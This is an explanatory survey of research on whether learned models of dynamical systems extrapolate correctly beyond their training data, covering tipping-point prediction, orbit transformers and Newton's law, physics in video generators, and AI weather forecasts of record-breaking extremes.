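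To test whether the transformers had learned that a threshold exists but put it in the wrong place, the researchers raised the parameter step by step and recorded where each model first predicted a collapse. They trained each type of model 50 times and started each trained model from 20 different stretches of data, giving 1,000 runs per type. The last two columns of the table give the share of runs that predicted a collapse anywhere in the search range and the average parameter value at which they first did so.

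| System | Training values | True threshold | Test value | Transformers | Reservoir computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 1.0 | 38%, at 1.150 | 100%, at 0.99986 |
| Electricity network | 2.98968, 2.98973, 2.98978 | 2.9898256 | 2.989830 | 0.1%, at 3.026 | 100%, at 2.98983 |
| Ikeda map | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 1.01 | 0% | 100%, at 1.0073 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 196, 197, 198 | 200.04 | 200.14 | 30%, at 200.332 | 94%, at 200.163 |

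Some transformers did predict a collapse, but far too late. For the food chain, their average prediction was 1.15, when the whole training range was only 0.02 wide. The reservoir computers were much closer, but their average for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation was slightly beyond the test value of 200.14, so some of them would still have predicted no collapse there.

Zhai and colleagues tried to fix the transformers by increasing the number of training values from three to 27 for the food chain, 21 for the electricity network and 31 for the Ikeda map, and by varying the network size from 670,000 to 15 million parameters. Neither change helped. A developer who had tested these transformers only in the safe regime would have had little reason to expect the failure.

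### How a reservoir computer works

A reservoir computer keeps an internal state r, a list of several hundred numbers. At each step it updates them by

r(t + Δt) = (1 − α) r(t) + α tanh(W r(t) + W_in x(t) + W_p (p + p₀)),

where x is the observed state, p is the parameter, p₀ is a constant offset, and α sets how fast r changes. The matrices W, W_in and W_p are random and stay as they are. Training fits only the output matrix W_out, so that W_out r matches the recorded state. This is a linear regression, and for the food chain it took under a second, compared with more than an hour and a half for a transformer. In a rollout, W_out r takes the place of x.

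Zhai and colleagues offer what they call a heuristic explanation. A reservoir computer is itself a dynamical system, and p acts on it as a continuous control. As p changes, the reservoir's attractor deforms along with the real system's, and it can disappear when the real one does. A transformer is a fixed function that maps a window of recent states (up to 512 in most of these experiments) to the next state. It can predict well by learning how recent oscillations usually continue, and it may use p only to slightly adjust their size or speed.

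This can't be the whole explanation, because a transformer that feeds on its own output is also a dynamical system, with the window as its state. An automatic search also tuned the reservoir's settings separately for each system, including how strongly p acts on it, whereas the main transformer used the same settings for the first three systems. In the electricity network, neighbouring training values differ by only 0.00005, and a transformer could easily learn to ignore an input that varies so little. The transformers were also less accurate within the safe regime, with errors 4 to 13 times as large as the reservoir computers' in the first three systems. The experiments don't show which of these differences made the transformers fail.

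The reservoir computers that Göring and colleagues tested on the marble were also dynamical systems, but that didn't help them with a region from which they had no data. In the food chain, by contrast, chaotic trajectories at three values of K show how the rule changes with K across the region they visit, and the step from 0.99 to 1.0 is no longer than the steps between the training values. But Zhai and colleagues say that no method can predict the exact time of the collapse or the state that follows, because the training data contain nothing about either. At best, a model of this kind can warn that a collapse is coming, and someone who wants to know how bad it will be needs another source.

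### Getting the dependence on the parameter right

Trede and colleagues ask what a network would need in order to extrapolate reliably to new parameter values. They restrict themselves to systems of the form

dx/dt = f₀(x) + p f₁(x),

in which the parameter enters in an *affine* way, as a multiplier of one part of the rule. This is a powerful assumption. If we know the rule at p = 1 and p = 2, then at p = 4 it must be three times the second minus twice the first. The bump-function trick no longer works along the parameter axis, since an affine rule can't agree with the truth at two values of p and depart from it later. Errors do grow, however. If both known rules may be off by up to e, the rule at p = 4 may be off by up to 5e. The assumption also says nothing about states that the data never reached.

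These models learn a whole family of systems at once. Most of the weights are shared across the family, and a small number of *features* l, often just one, adjusts them for each system: θ = θ_c + l θ_v. After training, the feature often tracks the real control parameter. Even so, in earlier work, increasing l further was usually not enough to reach a new regime, and the model had to be retrained on data from that regime. Trede and colleagues identify three structural causes of this limitation.

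A parameter in a real system usually affects only one or two mechanisms (in the Lorenz system, ρ appears in a single term), but in the network l adjusts every weight. The training data leave many of these adjustments undetermined, and any spurious ones grow in proportion to l outside the training range, until they create bifurcations that the real system doesn't have. The remedy is to penalise the adjustments during training so that most of them shrink towards zero, and to limit the number of independent patterns they can form.

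Changing a parameter may move a system's resting point and also change how quickly trajectories return to it, and the two effects can follow different laws. A network that uses one feature for both effects ties them together, which can limit how far the resting point moves. In the simplest network, dz/dt = Wz + h, the resting point is −h/W. If a single feature l sets both W = −(1 + l) and h = 2 + 3l, the resting point is (2 + 3l)/(1 + l), which starts at 2 and never exceeds 3, however large l becomes. In the Lorenz system, the resting points move outwards without limit, roughly as the square root of ρ. Trede and colleagues prove that larger networks have similar limits. Their remedy, *feature splitting*, uses one feature for the weights that affect local growth rates and another for those that only shift the motion. Adding a second feature without separating the weights in this way does not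 have the same effect.

A recurrent network predicts the state after a fixed time step. Even if the system's rate of change is affine in a parameter, the state after a step is a curved function of that parameter. Suppose a quantity decays at rate p and the step is 0.1. The true rule multiplies the quantity by e^(−0.1p) at each step, while a network that is affine in p and accurate for small p multiplies it by 1 − 0.1p. At p = 2 these factors are 0.819 and 0.8. At p = 30 they are 0.05 and −2, so the predicted quantity changes sign and doubles in size at every step instead of decaying toward zero.

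The first two remedies don't reduce the error from time steps, but we can estimate it from the network's weights. It is about half the square of the rate of change over one step, or 0.005p² in this example. If we tolerate an error of 0.02, we can extrapolate as far as p = 2. An overseer could treat a question beyond that limit as a reason for distrust. Being within the limit is a much weaker reason for trust, because the formula assumes that the network has learned the underlying rates correctly. Neural ODEs avoid the time-step error by predicting rates of change directly.

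Trede and colleagues tested the remedies on two systems, with ten trained models for each setting. The Selkov model describes oscillations in how cells break down sugar. Learned models with feature splitting, trained only on parameter values at which the system settles down, correctly predicted that it would begin to oscillate at lower values and stop again at still lower ones. For the Lorenz system, the models were trained on values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, where every trajectory comes to rest. Chaos sets in between 24 and 25. A recurrent network with the penalty on adjustments reproduced the chaos at ρ = 29, while one without the penalty predicted that the system would come to rest. Feature splitting accounted for most of the improvement in the Selkov model, and the penalty added no consistent gain. In the Lorenz system, splitting alone was not enough, and combining it with the penalty gave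 the lowest error.

### How much the remedies assume

Trede and colleagues describe their method as free of strong structural priors. It does assume less than SINDy, since the user only needs to know how the parameter enters the equations, not what the equations look like. Many textbook models meet this condition. In all four systems that Zhai and colleagues used, the parameter enters affinely, if 1/K is treated as the parameter of the food chain.

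However, Trede and colleagues include the Selkov and Lorenz systems among their examples of systems that fit the assumptions, so the tests only show what the remedies achieve when the assumptions hold. Temperature in a cell violates both assumptions. It affects almost every reaction, so its effect is not sparse, and it affects each reaction along a different curve, so no single change of variable can make its effect affine. Trede and colleagues note that a parameter that appears in several different forms needs a separate feature for each, which brings back the uncontrolled growth they set out to prevent. They list both assumptions as limitations.

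Predicting behavior at a new parameter value also requires an assumption about which feature value corresponds to it. Trede and colleagues fit a curve through the features of the training systems, choosing between two kinds of power law and a parabola by testing which best predicts held-out training systems. The user therefore has to know the parameter's value for each training system, though the network learns without it. The choice of curve also relies on data from the old regime, where several curves may fit about equally well but diverge outside it.

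### Models that need no training on the new system

Other researchers want a single model that can predict systems it has never trained on. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, which has only about 10,000 parameters. It consists of several small recurrent networks, or "experts", and a gating network that weights their predictions. The user supplies a short recording of the new system, known as the context. At every step, the gating network compares the current state with the context to set the weights, and the weighted average of the experts' predictions becomes the next state. The model is *zero-shot*, meaning that its parameters stay the same whatever system it is predicting.

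Hemmer and Durstewitz trained DynaMix on 34 simulated systems, all chaotic or cyclic, and tested it on 54 others. Given 2,000 steps of context, it reproduced the long-run behaviour of the new systems significantly better than general-purpose forecasting models such as Chronos. In the Lorenz system, for example, nearby trajectories separate at a rate of about 0.87. The rate was 0.96 in DynaMix's rollouts but 0.02 in those of Chronos, which kept repeating a stretch copied from the context. Although DynaMix was trained only on simulations, it also did well on many real recordings, including temperatures and brain activity, but Chronos came closer on road traffic.

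These tests are "out-of-domain", as Hemmer and Durstewitz call them, in the sense that the systems are new, but the context comes from the same regime that the model has to continue. In the marble's terms, DynaMix gets a recording of an unfamiliar marble in one valley and predicts how it will keep moving there. DynaMix could also start from states outside the range of the context, as in the Selkov model, where its predictions returned to the same oscillation. That is harder than continuation, but it doesn't require predicting an attractor that is absent from the context. DynaMix also has no input for a control parameter, so a user can't give it a recording made at K = 0.99 and ask what would happen at K = 1.0.

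Hemmer and Durstewitz acknowledge that tipping points cause severe difficulties for DynaMix and its competitors. Zhai and colleagues found the same problem with two other zero-shot models, Chronos-2 and Panda, even though Panda had trained on more than 20,000 simulated chaotic systems. They tested both models on the food chain on either side of its threshold. Panda predicted several cycles accurately in each case, but neither model reliably predicted that the food chain was about to collapse in one of them.

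## Do models that predict motion accurately learn the laws of motion?

A model can forecast well without having learned the transition rule, as Panda did with the food chain. Mechanics is a good field for studying this because physicists know the laws exactly and can check whether a model's answers obey them.

### Simulators with locality built in

One way to help a model generalise is to restrict the rules it can learn. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) represents fluids, rigid solids and deformable materials as thousands of particles and links neighbouring particles in a graph. To predict the next time step, a neural network computes a message for every linked pair, and each particle updates its state from the messages it receives. This process repeats for several rounds, so a particle's motion can depend on particles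 a few links away. The same network is used for every pair, so a single time step of one splash contains thousands of examples of the same rule.

These simulators were trained only on single time steps but generalised to new starting conditions, rollouts of thousands of steps and scenes with at least ten times as many particles. *Graph network for learning bi-directional physics* (2021) describes the graph as an inductive bias that minimises a particle's dependence on distant particles. A bigger tank of water has more particles, but their neighbourhoods are much like those in a small tank, so training data from small tanks still cover it. A far more violent impact could create neighbourhoods unlike any in the training data, and those would be out of distribution.

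Developers of language models and video generators usually build in much less structure. They train a general-purpose network, typically a transformer, on many sequences, and it has to learn the rule from that data.

### An orbit model without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this approach on planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins and gave the model the positions as tokens, the units a transformer reads. The training set had 20 billion tokens. On solar systems outside that set, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

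Kepler's ellipses would also predict these orbits almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe* to test whether the model had learned anything more like Newton's mechanics. The probe examines how a model extrapolates when it learns a new task from a few examples. If the model's internal organisation follows the true state of the system, its answers on the new task should depend only on that state.

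The probe is easiest to follow in a toy world that they also tested. An agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both end at position 2.

1. Give every position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a few sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
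3. Ask the model to label other sequences.
4. Repeat with many random labellings.

Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to and m(x) for the label the model gives it. Two probabilities summarise the results:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Both measures are necessary because a model that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish one state from another. Vafa and colleagues report both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

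When the line had five positions, every model's top prediction for the next token was a legal move. But on the probe, the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the models did better with fewer positions.

The board game Othello gave worse results. After training on 20 million games, the models' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. But a transformer trained this way was no better at respecting the state of the board than one with random initial weights (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at distinguishing between boards (0.62 against 0.84). The models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some tiles wrong, but the board it produced still had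 the correct legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves can differ in what a move would do several turns later.

For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the orbit model on 100 small datasets, each with a different linear function of the state as its target. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

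A more direct test asked for the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, to find out what law its predictions followed. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When a model received the true state as input, the same search found Newton's law every time.

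A search for formulas will return something even when the predictions are erratic, so the five formulas are better evidence that the model had no general law than that it had five separate ones. The test was also harder than it looks, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass if its sun is much heavier, so recorded positions contain little information about that mass, which is a factor in the force. But the positions do show the distance, so its absence from most of the formulas is hard to excuse.

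### Why the orbit model failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated which design choices were responsible, starting with the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers. These lists start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. The model that Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a planet's coordinates from the lists had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. A network can't reliably compute distances from coordinates this imprecise, let alone a force that depends on distance.

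Using fewer bins improved the map more than anything else the researchers tried, though very coarse bins make the predictions less precise. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, an equally good map with twice as many bins required about 2.2 times as much data.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that they worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that accumulated during rollouts until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the model far more robust, a remedy Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues had used in their particle simulators. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

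Even this improved model did not learn Newton's law. It took up to 100 past positions as input and fit an ellipse to them. A *linear probe*, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

Newton's law needs much less history. For a short time step Δt, a planet at position r moves according to

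r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a, where a = −GM r(t) / |r(t)|³.

GM was the same for every orbit in this experiment, so the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. When Liu and colleagues limited the transformer's input to two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

However, the model with the long history made more accurate predictions. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. A developer who chose the model with the lower forecast error would therefore choose the one that had not learned the force.

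So transformers can learn to compute Newton's force, and the failure that Vafa and colleagues found came from how they set up their model. Their more general point still holds, because an R² above 0.9999 on orbits did not show which rule the model had learned. The fix also relied on prior knowledge. Choosing a history of two positions requires knowing that position and velocity determine how a planet will move, and nobody knows the equivalent for an economy or a company's computer network. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to do better on trajectories unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation.

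### How well video models obey physics

Roboticists use video models to judge robot policies, so it matters whether models that predict pixels also learn mechanics. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied this using simulated two-dimensional motion. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), that study showed that larger video models still failed to extrapolate simple mechanics beyond their training data and instead imitated the nearest training example. For instance, if the training videos showed balls moving at 1 to 4 metres per second, a model following this pattern would generate a ball moving at 4 metres per second when it should move at 6.

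Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, looked for this pattern in three publicly available video models and found a different one. They requested a particular value for gravity, bounciness or another physical property, tracked the object in the resulting video, and calculated the value that matched its motion. In two of the three models, the request had no measurable effect. The value depended instead on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the noise from which the model generates a video. Projectiles generated from the same seed fell under the same gravity whatever strength the researchers requested, and changing the seed changed that gravity. A benchmark that averages over seeds would miss this. However, the test scenes were simple computer drawings, and the models may respond better to realistic images.

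The Physics-IQ benchmark uses real footage of 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the opening of a video, or only the last frame before the action, and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how strongly things move. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as closely as two takes of the same experiment match each other.

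*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movements in 59. One prompt did not specify the speed of a rolling tennis ball, so a model could have obeyed the laws of mechanics and still scored badly. On the corrected benchmark, the best of six models, xAI's Grok Imagine Video, scored 34.8. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025, but 15.7 with the same prompts by April 2026.

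Newer benchmarks check whether a model's videos obey physical relationships, without comparing them to a recording. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures relationships like this in 40 tasks. The best of eight models in October 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. Animations that the researchers drew to obey the laws scored 97.53 on the physical measurements, so most of the shortfall probably doesn't come from the measuring method.

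Scores varied widely between tasks. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling in connected vessels, but the average for free fall was only 26.61, even though every free-fall video passed a check for visual consistency. No model earned any points for physics on a task that showed floating ice with a stone inside it. The water level should drop when the ice melts, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while it floats with the ice, but only its own volume after it sinks.

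A wrong law can also be hard to notice when only one object is moving. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, give the example of a generated video in which a block slides down a slope. It looks realistic. But when the model generates two blocks of different mass on identical slopes, they reach the bottom at different times, although mass should make no difference. For tests like this, the benchmark compares two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal:

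score = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

None of the six models averaged more than 0.42 across eight kinds of motion, and larger versions did no better than smaller ones. In a test of this form, a score of 0.42 means one quantity is almost four times the other. The same models all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a popular benchmark of visual quality.

### Shaking a lamp

A model can score low on these benchmarks because it hasn't learned the law, or because it has learned the law but wrongly estimated the ball's speed in the first frame. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate them.

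Their videos show a lamp that hangs from a ceiling during an earthquake. If u is the sideways position of the ceiling and θ is the lamp's angle from the vertical, the lamp obeys

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ,

where primes are rates of change, ω sets the natural speed of the swing, ζ is the damping and L is the lamp's effective length. The researchers adapted six image-to-video models by training a small number of additional weights on 5,206 simulated videos. The training objective only rewarded accurate video and did not mention physics. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, so the experiment shows what video models can learn and not what they can do off the shelf.

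Each model receives a picture of the lamp and a record of how the ceiling moves, then generates 12 seconds of video. It does this in a rollout, adding two seconds at a time based on the last two seconds of its own output.

To test interventions, Li and colleagues took 24 unseen cases and changed the shaking halfway through by halving it, switching it to a different movement or stopping it. This produced 63 branches, each identical to its original case up to that point. A model succeeded on a branch if the error in its predicted change was less than half the size of the true change and the two changes were positively correlated. A prediction that ignored the new shaking would have failed on every branch. Wan, the most accurate model overall, succeeded on 60 of the 63 branches, four other models on 53 to 63, and SANA on 27.

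The training data were unusually good for this purpose because an earthquake's shaking varies a great deal and does not depend on how the lamp is swinging. The recordings therefore contained the excitation that the thermostat's log lacked.

Following edits accurately still doesn't show which laws a model has learned, because most of the motion consists of small swings that a simplified linear equation describes well. Li and colleagues therefore tested three effects, each of which requires a more complete model of the lamp. *Resonance* means that the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency. The *arc* is the path that the rigid rod forces the lamp to follow, so that it rises at both ends of its swing. *Softening* means that large swings take longer than small ones, because sin θ grows more slowly than θ. The time for a full swing that starts at angle θ₀, in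 radians, is approximately

T(θ₀) ≈ T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16),

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing. A swing from 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one from 10 degrees.

| Model | Mean horizontal error | Resonance | Arc | Softening, after 2 s of history | Softening, from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | with 3 of 4 seeds |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
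| Helios | 24.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos | 24.9 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA | 62.0 mm | yes | no | no | no |

Surprisingly, five of the six models learned the softening effect, although the training data contained very little evidence of it. Over the two-second training windows, the nonlinear correction amounted to 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, so a model that ignored it would have had almost the same training error.

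A model might pass this test by copying the rhythm of the two seconds of history it receives. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the history with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but had the same rhythm whatever its size. The swings the models predicted still slowed at large angles by nearly as much as before.

Only about 1% of the windows in the training data included swings beyond 45 degrees. The tests went no further than 60 degrees, where the lamp still moves in the familiar way and is far from a tipping point.

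### Law, state and propagation

The last two columns of the table differ because predicting motion from a law requires a starting state. The lamp's state includes both its position and its velocity, and a single frame shows only the position. When Li and colleagues gave Hunyuan one frame of a lamp released from rest at 60 degrees, it generated a video in which the lamp stayed there instead of falling. When they gave it two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, it continued the swing correctly. From 10 or 20 degrees, close to the resting position in which every training video began, all six models could start a swing from one frame almost every time.

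The researchers distinguish three abilities that can fail separately. A model has to learn the transition rule (the *law*), estimate the state correctly from the images it receives (the *state estimate*), and pass the state on accurately from one window of a rollout to the next (*propagation*).

Propagation errors build up according to

e(w + 1) ≈ J e(w) + ξ,

where e(w) is the error after window w, J describes how the lamp's own motion carries that error forward, and ξ is the new error that the next window adds. The lamp has so little damping that an inherited error shrinks by only 2 to 4% in two seconds. When Li and colleagues replaced each model's own output with the true history, 61 to 76% of the horizontal error disappeared. Timing mattered a great deal. For five of the models, a true history that was two frames late, a twelfth of a second, was worse than the model's own imperfect output.

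Substituting the true history also helps locate the source of an error. If the predictions become accurate, the model has learned the law and the problem lies in the state; otherwise, the error has another source. Li and colleagues found an error that remained when they trained Wan on a block that rocks on the floor and loses speed each time it hits the ground. In the rollouts, the block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have, and still less than half as much when the model was given the true history. They suggest that brief events such as impacts provide too weak a training signal, whereas softening affects every swing. Impacts may matter most to an overseer who wants to know whether something will break or fall over.

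The models could also have learned to get the lamp's length from either of two sources, because every training example gave it as a number and showed it in the picture, and the two always agreed. When the researchers made them disagree, the models followed the picture. Changing the number should have altered the lamp's natural period by 17%, but the natural period of Wan's swing typically changed by only 0.31%. Someone who typed in a greater length to see how a longer lamp would swing would get almost the same answer as before, even if the model had predicted held-out videos accurately.

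Most of the models extrapolated when the picture itself showed a lamp length outside the training range. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the tests included lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Wan, Hunyuan and Helios always made the 0.70-metre lamp swing like one shorter than 0.81 metres, and the 1.76-metre lamp like one longer than 1.51 metres. If they had followed the nearest-example pattern that Kang and colleagues reported, each lamp would have swung like the training lamp closest to it in length.

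Wan's earlier training on ordinary video seems to explain why it generalized. Li and colleagues also trained two models on the lamp videos alone. These models had about half of Wan's error on validation cases, and both learned the softening. But they extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. When shown three lamps at once, the two models merged them into a single lamp in the middle, where the lamp was in every training video.

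As in the orbit dispute, the models with the lowest error on familiar cases were not the ones that generalised best. A model can also have learned a law and still make large errors. When the researchers removed a small set of weights from the version of Wan they had trained on several systems, its error on the lamp grew 4.5-fold, yet it still passed all three tests. Most of the additional error arose because the model made the lamp swing as if it were 10% shorter than it was.

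### Physical information that may not reach the video

Networks may also contain physical information that they do not use when they generate a video. Esmati and colleagues studied models that create videos by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They ran this process backwards on existing videos and recorded the network's internal activity. Some of the videos showed possible events and others showed impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. A linear probe on a small version of Wan classified the videos as possible or impossible with an average accuracy of 81.27%.

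The probe did no better than chance on the compressed video that the network receives as input, so the information must come from the network's own processing. Other probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with an R² of at least 0.88.

Esmati and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that such models generate videos that break the same laws. The October 2026 benchmark also suggests this, since larger relatives of two models they probed, Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX 1.5, scored only 35.66 and 18.81 out of 100. A wrong state estimate could explain part of these low scores, as it does for Hunyuan's motionless lamp.

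But a successful probe only shows that the network contains the information, not that the information affects the output. When the researchers disrupted the network one layer at a time during generation, the videos' plausibility fell most at layers other than those where the probe was most accurate. So the physical information that is easiest to read from a network may have little influence on its answer to a what-if question.

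## Do learned models of weather, climate and the economy answer what-if questions correctly?

Weather forecasters already use learned dynamics models daily, and researchers can compare them with physics-based forecasts of the same weather on millions of cases. A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. In average conditions, the best of them match or beat the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading physics-based system. Researchers disagree about how well the models predict weather beyond anything in their training data.

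### The dispute over records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. An event counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each grid cell and time counted separately.

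Across all cases, the learned models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. On record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at almost every *lead time*, the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. HRES showed much less of this pattern. The lead author, Zhongwei Zhang, says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the learned models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling", whereas a model built on the laws of physics has none.

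If this is right, it matters beyond weather forecasting, because a learned model that can't predict anything more extreme than its training examples would understate the outcomes an overseer worries about.

### Why a perfect average misses records

The three learned models are *deterministic*, meaning they give one number for each place and time. Their developers trained them largely to minimise squared or absolute error, which rewards forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. With squared error, the best single number is the *conditional mean*, the average of the possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows.

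Suppose the same weather map has appeared on 100 days. The temperature reached 42 °C on 20 of them and 37 °C on the other 80, and the old record is 40 °C. The conditional mean is 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 37 = 38 °C. A model that predicts 38 °C every time has the lowest possible squared error, but it never predicts a record. If we look only at the 20 record-breaking days, its forecast is always 4 °C too low.

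The table compares this model with three others. The last column uses the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability that a record is broken, and o is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days | Brier score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 38 °C | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Always 42 °C | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |
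| One possible outcome, drawn at random | 8 | 20 | 0.32 |
| 20% chance of 42 °C, 80% chance of 37 °C | – | – | 0.16 |

Scoring only the record days makes the useless forecast of 42 °C look perfect, because it leaves out the 80 false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The Brier score, where lower is better, avoids it. If the forecast probability of a record is p and the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. A score is called *proper* if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities.

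Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general version of the example. Even an ideal forecast of the mean is too low on average for outcomes above a given threshold, and raising the threshold never reduces this shortfall. An error that grows with the size of the record therefore does not prove that there is a ceiling.

But this doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues, whose argument depends on the contrast with HRES. A physics-based run produces one possible future, like the third row of the table. On record days, those random draws average 38 °C, which is too low by the same four degrees. Selecting the record days penalises both kinds of forecast, so something else must explain why HRES did better.

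One candidate is the data that researchers treat as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's *operational analysis*, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the heat records of 2020 and varied the reference alone. For forecasts two days ahead, the typical error was:

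| Reference for measuring errors | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C |
| Operational analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C |

Each model has the smaller error when the reference is the dataset it started from. Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES with operational versions of two learned models, using the operational analysis as the truth for all of them, and HRES did better, which fits the second row. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues chose, so the original finding is more robust for wind.

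Another possible explanation is how often each model predicts extremes. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts for 2022 in several ways. HRES tended to score better when only observed extremes counted, and the learned models generally scored better when false alarms were also penalised. The learned models predicted extremes too rarely and mostly lost points for misses, while HRES predicted them more often and mostly lost points for false alarms. Neither kind of score is neutral, because the first ignores false alarms and one of the alternatives can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

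The learned models' errors came more from forecasting on the wrong scale than from a lack of information. If a model's forecast rises from 36 to 38 °C before every record, it gives useful warning even though 38 °C is too low. A statistical correction can turn that warning into a probability. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to every model and found the learned ones more informative about extremes in most settings, including records. However, they fitted the correction to the test data, so the result shows what the forecasts could achieve, not how well a forecaster would have done at the time.

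### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer learned models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures whose spread shows how uncertain the forecast is. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to predict record-breaking events poorly too, since they train on the same history. Two studies from October 2026 tested this by comparing such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares a physics-based ensemble with Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the Brier score for heat records was 21% better with GenCast and 24% better with WeatherNext 2 than with the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to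 21% for the learned ensembles. During the July 2022 heatwave, London was hotter than all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

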